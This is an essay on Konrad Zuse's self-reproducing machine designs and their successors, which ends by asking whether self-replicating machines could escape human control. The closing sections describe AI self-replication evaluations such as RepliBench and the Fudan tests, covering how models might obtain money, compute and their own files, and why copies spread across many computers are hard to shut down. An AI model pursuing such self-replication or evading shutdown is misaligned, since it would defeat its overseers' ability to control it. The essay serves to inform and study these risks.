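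Eibisch received her doctorate in 2015. The fullest account of the line is her 271-page book, *Selbstreproduzierende Maschinen* (2016).

She did get a different Zuse machine, the helix tower, working again. She documented and repaired it for her diploma thesis, *Der Helixturm von Konrad Zuse* (2009). Zuse worked on the tower, which extends and retracts itself, from 1989 until his death in 1995 and finished a working model in 1993. As a single gear turns, curved metal segments slide out of eight magazines and stack up in a spiral to form a tube 2.7 metres high. Bock and Eibisch (2010), in *The Helix-Tower by Konrad Zuse*, count 6,295 parts in the model and list wind turbines, radio masts and lookout towers as the uses he had in mind. They also cite Zuse's friend Jürgen Alex, who wrote that Zuse saw the tower as a symbol of his self-reproducing systems. The tower does not reproduce itself,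 since it only stacks ready-made segments.

### Machines made from a few kinds of part

Zuse's four-millimetre system was an early attempt to limit the number of different parts a self-reproducing machine needs, and later engineers took this much further. Langford's 2017 proposal, with thirteen basic kinds of part, is the clearest example. Other designs use only one kind of unit, or very few. *More Recent Developments* traces a line of work from Penrose's wooden blocks to magnetic and electromechanical units, and then to the programmable robot modules of Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues (2003) and Victor Zykov and colleagues (2005). Most of these systems are designed to produce exact copies of themselves, as Zuse wanted the SRS 72 to do.

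Counting the kinds of part can be misleading, however. A robot made of identical modules needs only one kind of part from outside, but if each module contains a motor and a circuit board, the frame has to include a motor factory and an electronics factory. The SRS 72 had simpler parts and more kinds of them. Langford's list avoids some of this trouble by keeping the parts basic, but assembly then takes many more steps.

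Embryonics, a project of the late 1990s, developed integrated circuits that could repair and replicate themselves without mechanical assembly. Such a circuit reproduces by setting up the same pattern in another region of a chip, so the silicon has to be there already. Like von Neumann's cellular model, it copies organisation but does not make the material.

3D printing addresses the making of parts. A printer turns plastic or metal stock into many different shapes, so it can raise closure without a separate machine tool for each shape. Taylor and Dorin surveyed work up to about 2020 and found rapid progress, but no technology that could print a complete robot without help. Electronics, motors and power sources were still obstacles because they combine several materials in one part. Taylor and Dorin also judged that block and module systems needed much more development before they could show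 any significant evolution in practice. These systems reproduce slowly and only in rather specialised surroundings.

At that point, the robots that could assemble copies of themselves still needed ready-made modules, and people still had to assemble robots from printed parts.

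## Could self-reproducing machines escape human control?

Zuse's speeches of 1979 and 1987 contain no warning that self-reproducing machines might multiply out of control, and neither do the passages Taylor and Dorin quote from his papers of 1957 and 1967. Other people raised that worry. Zuse did expect machines to outdo humans, and he mostly looked forward to it.

### What Zuse expected

At the end of the 1957 lecture, Zuse suggested that seed cells could also manufacture computing devices. In the translation in *From Idea to Reality*, these might one day be "able to perform … inventions and mathematical developments … better than man". Taylor and Dorin describe this hopeful forecast as a route to evolving artificial intelligence, but in the words they quote, Zuse predicts only the result, not how it would be reached.

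Zuse had been making such forecasts for years. In *Konrad Zuse*, he recalled telling friends in 1938 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in fifty years. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, nine years later than he had predicted.

The word "Supertechnik" in the title of Zuse's August 1966 typescript was probably less ominous than it sounds in English. He left it out of the November version but used it again a year later in *Von der Automation zur Supertechnik* (Zuse 1967), "From automation to super-technology", which sounds like a forecast of progress. According to *More Recent Developments*, he ended the article he published that year by admitting that his ideas seemed "a bit fantastic" but saying that people must have the courage to consider them.

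He was more confident in October 1979, when the University of Hamburg gave him an honorary doctorate. The university's record of the day, *Dokumentation der Kolloquiums zu Ehren von Prof. Dr. e.h. Konrad Zuse* (Ceruzzi, Jessen and colleagues 1979), includes his speech in German and English. "I am convinced that a revolutionary step is ahead of us", he said of self-reproduction in technology. He also expected "gigantic data processing systems" to administer and control the globe, and his only comment on this prospect was that there was still a lot to do. At Lund in 1987 he predicted a "complete revolution" in production and complained that his idea had met with "complete opposition". He meant that people would not consider so radical a solution, and he did not say that they thought it dangerous.

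Zuse came closer to a warning in his autobiography, though he was writing about computers. He recalled hesitating to let the results of a calculation alter the program that controlled the machine, even though it would have taken only one wire. He thought people could foresee and control what computers did as long as that wire was missing, but that it would be hard to say where to stop once it was in place.

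Zuse may have had the same hesitation in mind when he chose the title *Faust, Mephistopheles und der Rechner* (Zuse 1995) for a lecture in Namur, Belgium, four months before his death. But the title, which refers to the scholar who makes a pact with the devil, is poor evidence that he feared self-reproducing machines. He had used nearly the same title twelve years earlier for a talk in Nuremberg, *Faust, Mephisto und Computer* (Zuse 1983), so he probably didn't choose it as a last warning. An English version, *Faust, Mephistopheles and computer* (Zuse 1988), appeared in a book on neural computers. He could also use "Faustian" as praise. In Hamburg he contrasted the static thinking of the ancient Greeks with the "faustische" thinking of the West, and put the theory of the seed cell on the Faustian side.

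Zuse was secretive about this work in old age, but not because he thought it dangerous. When Tech Monitor profiled him at 85, he was still working on "self-regenerating systems" in a basement workshop that he would not show to guests. He said he had suffered for being too early with his inventions and did not intend to be too early again.

### The argument for losing control

The argument that people could lose control of self-reproducing machines has three premises:

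1. The machines multiply without human work.
2. Heritable variation changes what later machines do.
3. The machines need nothing that people can withhold.

If all three are true, the machines become more numerous, their behaviour drifts away from what their designers wanted, and nobody can stop them by cutting off a supply. Heritable variation isn't always necessary, though. A harmful machine that copies itself perfectly could also escape control, since every copy would do as much damage as the first.

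Writers of fiction usually imagined a different kind of escape. *Afterword (2024)*, a chapter Taylor and Dorin added to their book four years after publication, describes Edmond Hamilton's story "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which an artificial brain escapes from its inventor's laboratory and builds an army of giants. The brain limits the giants' power so that they can't revolt against it, a precaution its inventor hadn't taken with the brain. In Henry Hasse's "He Who Shrank" (1936), machines drive their makers off their planet after one of the machines has secretly improved itself. In both stories, people lose control to a machine that is cleverer than they expected, and reproduction only makes matters worse. A self-reproducing lathe doesn't have to be clever, so the three premises need to be tested separately from fears of superior intelligence.

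### Multiplying without human work

Zuse's planted factory of 1957 would have satisfied this premise, except that people delivered its raw materials and energy. His 1967 system would not have, because it relied on its frame for parts and control. In Hamburg he proposed an even more modest first step, a set of machine tools built from the same types of parts as their products. He did not claim that it would fully reproduce itself, and he added that "Man can be included in such a system". If each copy needs a human fitter, the system can multiply only as fast as people can hire fitters.

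The time people would have to react depends on how fast the machines multiply. The German inventor John Adolphus Etzler, whom *Afterword (2024)* identifies as an early advocate of self-reproducing machinery, based his 1833 financial calculations on a tenfold increase in machines every year. At that rate, one machine would become a million in six years. At the slowest rate that Edward Moore thought worth paying for, a doubling about every 14 years, one artificial plant would take 280 years to become a million. Investors would want much faster growth, which would leave less time to notice a mistake.

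### Machines that evolve

In 1956, Moore advised against giving his plants the ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". Taylor and Dorin rightly call this wise, but the advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Moore took the logic of reproduction from von Neumann, and a machine that copies its own tape will evolve unless somebody prevents it, because no copying is perfect.

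Suppose the tape has a million symbols and the copying unit gets one symbol in a billion wrong. Only one tape in a thousand then contains a new error. But a population that grows from one machine to a million makes about a million tapes, so about a thousand of them will introduce a change.

A designer can reduce this number by ending each tape with a 20-digit binary check number and having each machine reject any tape that fails the check. Only about one faulty tape in a million then passes by chance, so the expected number of altered machines falls from a thousand to a thousandth. A checking unit may break down in one machine, but its offspring don't inherit the fault, because the tape still describes a sound unit. Accidental evolution is therefore the easiest of the three premises for a designer to defeat, if the designer wants to.

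Zuse's 1967 design avoids the problem in another way. Its workshops receive their instructions from outside instead of copying them. An error in the master copy reaches every workshop, but people can correct it in one place. Zuse may not have wanted to keep this arrangement permanently. In the Hamburg speech he contrasted axiom systems, which need a mathematician to derive results from them, with a seed cell, whose rules of development are "integrated features of the system". If the rules are inside the seed, people no longer hold the master copy.

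Reproduction by self-inspection would be even riskier. Richard Laing used automaton models to show that machines that reproduce by copying their own current structure can pass on changes acquired during their working lives. A machine shop that reproduced this way would copy its worn bearings and makeshift repairs along with its design.

Software experiments show that evolution can produce results nobody intended. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist who ran the first computer experiments in artificial evolution in 1953, later tried to breed patterns of numbers that were good at a simple game called Tac Tix. Several runs produced some improvement, but in at least one run a parasite evolved and stopped its host from improving further. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray saw parasites evolve in Tierra, a system in which small programs compete for memory and processor time.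 These short programs could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' code to do it.

Parasites are still far from machines with purposes of their own. In their 2020 survey, Taylor and Dorin found that every artificial evolutionary system had settled down after an initial burst of novelty. A more serious possibility is that machines redesign themselves on purpose. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin discussed this in 1991 and expected artificial life forms that reproduce and evolve to appear within fifty to a hundred years. Deliberate redesign doesn't depend on a lucky copying error, and a check number can't prevent it if the machine is allowed to write a new tape.

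### What people can withhold

In 1958, Lionel Penrose's film of his self-reproducing wooden blocks was shown at a genetics congress in Montreal. The *Montreal Gazette* feared that such work might lead to something "out of control" and called its implications "tremendous—and a little terrifying". The blocks themselves posed little danger, because they moved only when somebody shook their channel and could join only with other blocks that somebody had carved. Artorga, a cybernetics organisation, sold the simplest model to schools. The newspaper's concern about later machines was reasonable, but to escape control, such a machine would first have to find its own energy and parts.

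Moore's artificial plants were meant to do this, and he wanted to give them wheels or a propeller so that they could spread out and avoid overcrowding. They would run on sunlight at the seashore, which nobody could cut off. Of the 1950s proposals, this one comes closest to satisfying the third premise. Moore's advice about evolution therefore looks inadequate, since the plants could cover a coast without ever evolving. *From Idea to Reality* notes that his article has only one sentence on possible ecological problems.

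Zuse's concept of the frame is useful here, although he didn't devise it for safety. It identifies what a system needs from outside, which people could cut off. A workshop that can't make its own motors stops multiplying when the motors stop arriving, and one that takes its instructions from an outside computer stops when someone switches the computer off. The systems Zuse would call least autonomous are generally the easiest to stop.

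But Zuse regarded that dependence as a shortcoming, and each stage of his development plan would remove one more means of control. His unpublished idea of seed cells that feed themselves on other planets would remove nearly all of them. The physicist Frank Tipler, writing in 1980 about self-reproducing spacecraft, assumed that their makers could still send them new instructions by radio. Even from the nearest star, a question and its answer would take more than eight years, so such a machine would have to operate on its own most of the time.

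If self-reproducing machines can't make all their own parts, people can stop them by withholding the missing ones, but only if they notice the danger and agree to act. Both the owners and the suppliers have commercial reasons not to. The owner of a self-reproducing factory wants more factories, and a motor supplier that stops deliveries for safety reasons may lose the business to a competitor.

### Later proposals for keeping control

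The 1980 NASA study group thought that machines able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably have to be able to reprogram themselves. Nobody can write instructions in advance for every boulder or broken drill on the Moon. But such a machine might also rewrite its instruction to stop.

In their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas, who had worked on the NASA study, and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote that people can keep self-reproducing machines under control by directing them from outside or by controlling supplies they need. In one such design, a central computer broadcasts every instruction, and the machines have no program of their own to follow when the signal stops. This resembles the outside control Zuse proposed in 1967, but he chose it because he thought it would be practical, while Freitas and Merkle recommended it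 for safety.

The two positions are compatible. NASA's point applies to machines that work in the wild, and Freitas and Merkle showed that nobody has to build those. In a factory hall, where every part arrives in a known place, a self-reproducing machine has little need to reprogram itself. But a machine that can look after itself in a desert or on an asteroid is worth more than one that can't, so someone will want to build it. Freitas and Merkle accepted this and called for a legal ban on self-reproducing machines that are not inherently safe. A ban would need inspectors who can tell which designs are safe, and it would do little to stop someone building in secret.

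The Foresight Institute, an American organisation concerned with nanotechnology, had already drafted voluntary guidelines in 1999. The guidelines rule out artificial replicators that can reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment and discourage evolution in self-reproducing manufacturing systems. Zuse's 1967 workshop would comply with both provisions, but Moore's seashore plants would break the first even if they never evolved.

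Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, extends the concern to software. It states that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity must be subject to strict safety and control measures. It doesn't specify the measures, which is a weakness because some measures that suit a factory don't suit a program.

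### When the copy is a program

In Hamburg, Zuse said that the self-replication of computers was "already to a certain extent reality". He was referring to hardware, since computers calculated the patterns for miniature circuits and automatic plotters drew them. Programs that copied themselves had also appeared by then. The first computer viruses date from the 1970s, and in November 1988 Robert Morris's worm spread across the Internet and caused widespread damage without evolving. Administrators got rid of it by disconnecting computers and repairing the software it exploited, which in effect deprived it of the surroundings it needed.

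A worm does only what its author wrote, but AI models that can plan and use a computer might deal with obstacles nobody had foreseen. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether models could copy themselves. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's files, setting up a working copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Given ten attempts, the best of the five models tested succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. Models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long periods. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% to about 60% in two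 years.

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could already replicate themselves without human help. This conflicts with the RepliBench result less than it seems to, because a system in the Fudan tests only had to start a separate working copy on a computer where it already had its own files and the freedom to use them. RepliBench also tested whether a model could get the money, the files and the computer, so the Fudan systems were reproducing in a frame that supplied much more. Both sets of results come from models of 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the failures don't show what current models can't do.

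All three premises look different for a program. Once a suitable computer is available, a program can multiply with almost no work, because copying a file requires no foundry, lathe or motors. The hard part of Zuse's problem, making the parts, disappears because people have already built the computers for other purposes and connected them to one another.

Accidental variation is less of a worry with AI models than in a machine shop. Computers copy files exactly and can check the result, so a million copies of a model can be identical. A copy is more likely to change because a person or another AI system deliberately retrains it or gives it different instructions. Such deliberate change is closer to what Farmer and Belin had in mind than to Barricelli's parasites.

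Programs still need electricity, processors and access to accounts, all of which people can withhold, but no single person controls them all. Zuse's engineer could walk across the workshop and turn off the power, whereas a program that has spread across twenty countries runs on computers with hundreds of owners, most of whom don't know it is there. For now, the largest models are easier to detect because they need expensive specialised processors. A copy that occupies these processors costs their owner money every hour, which gives the owner a good reason to find out what is running.
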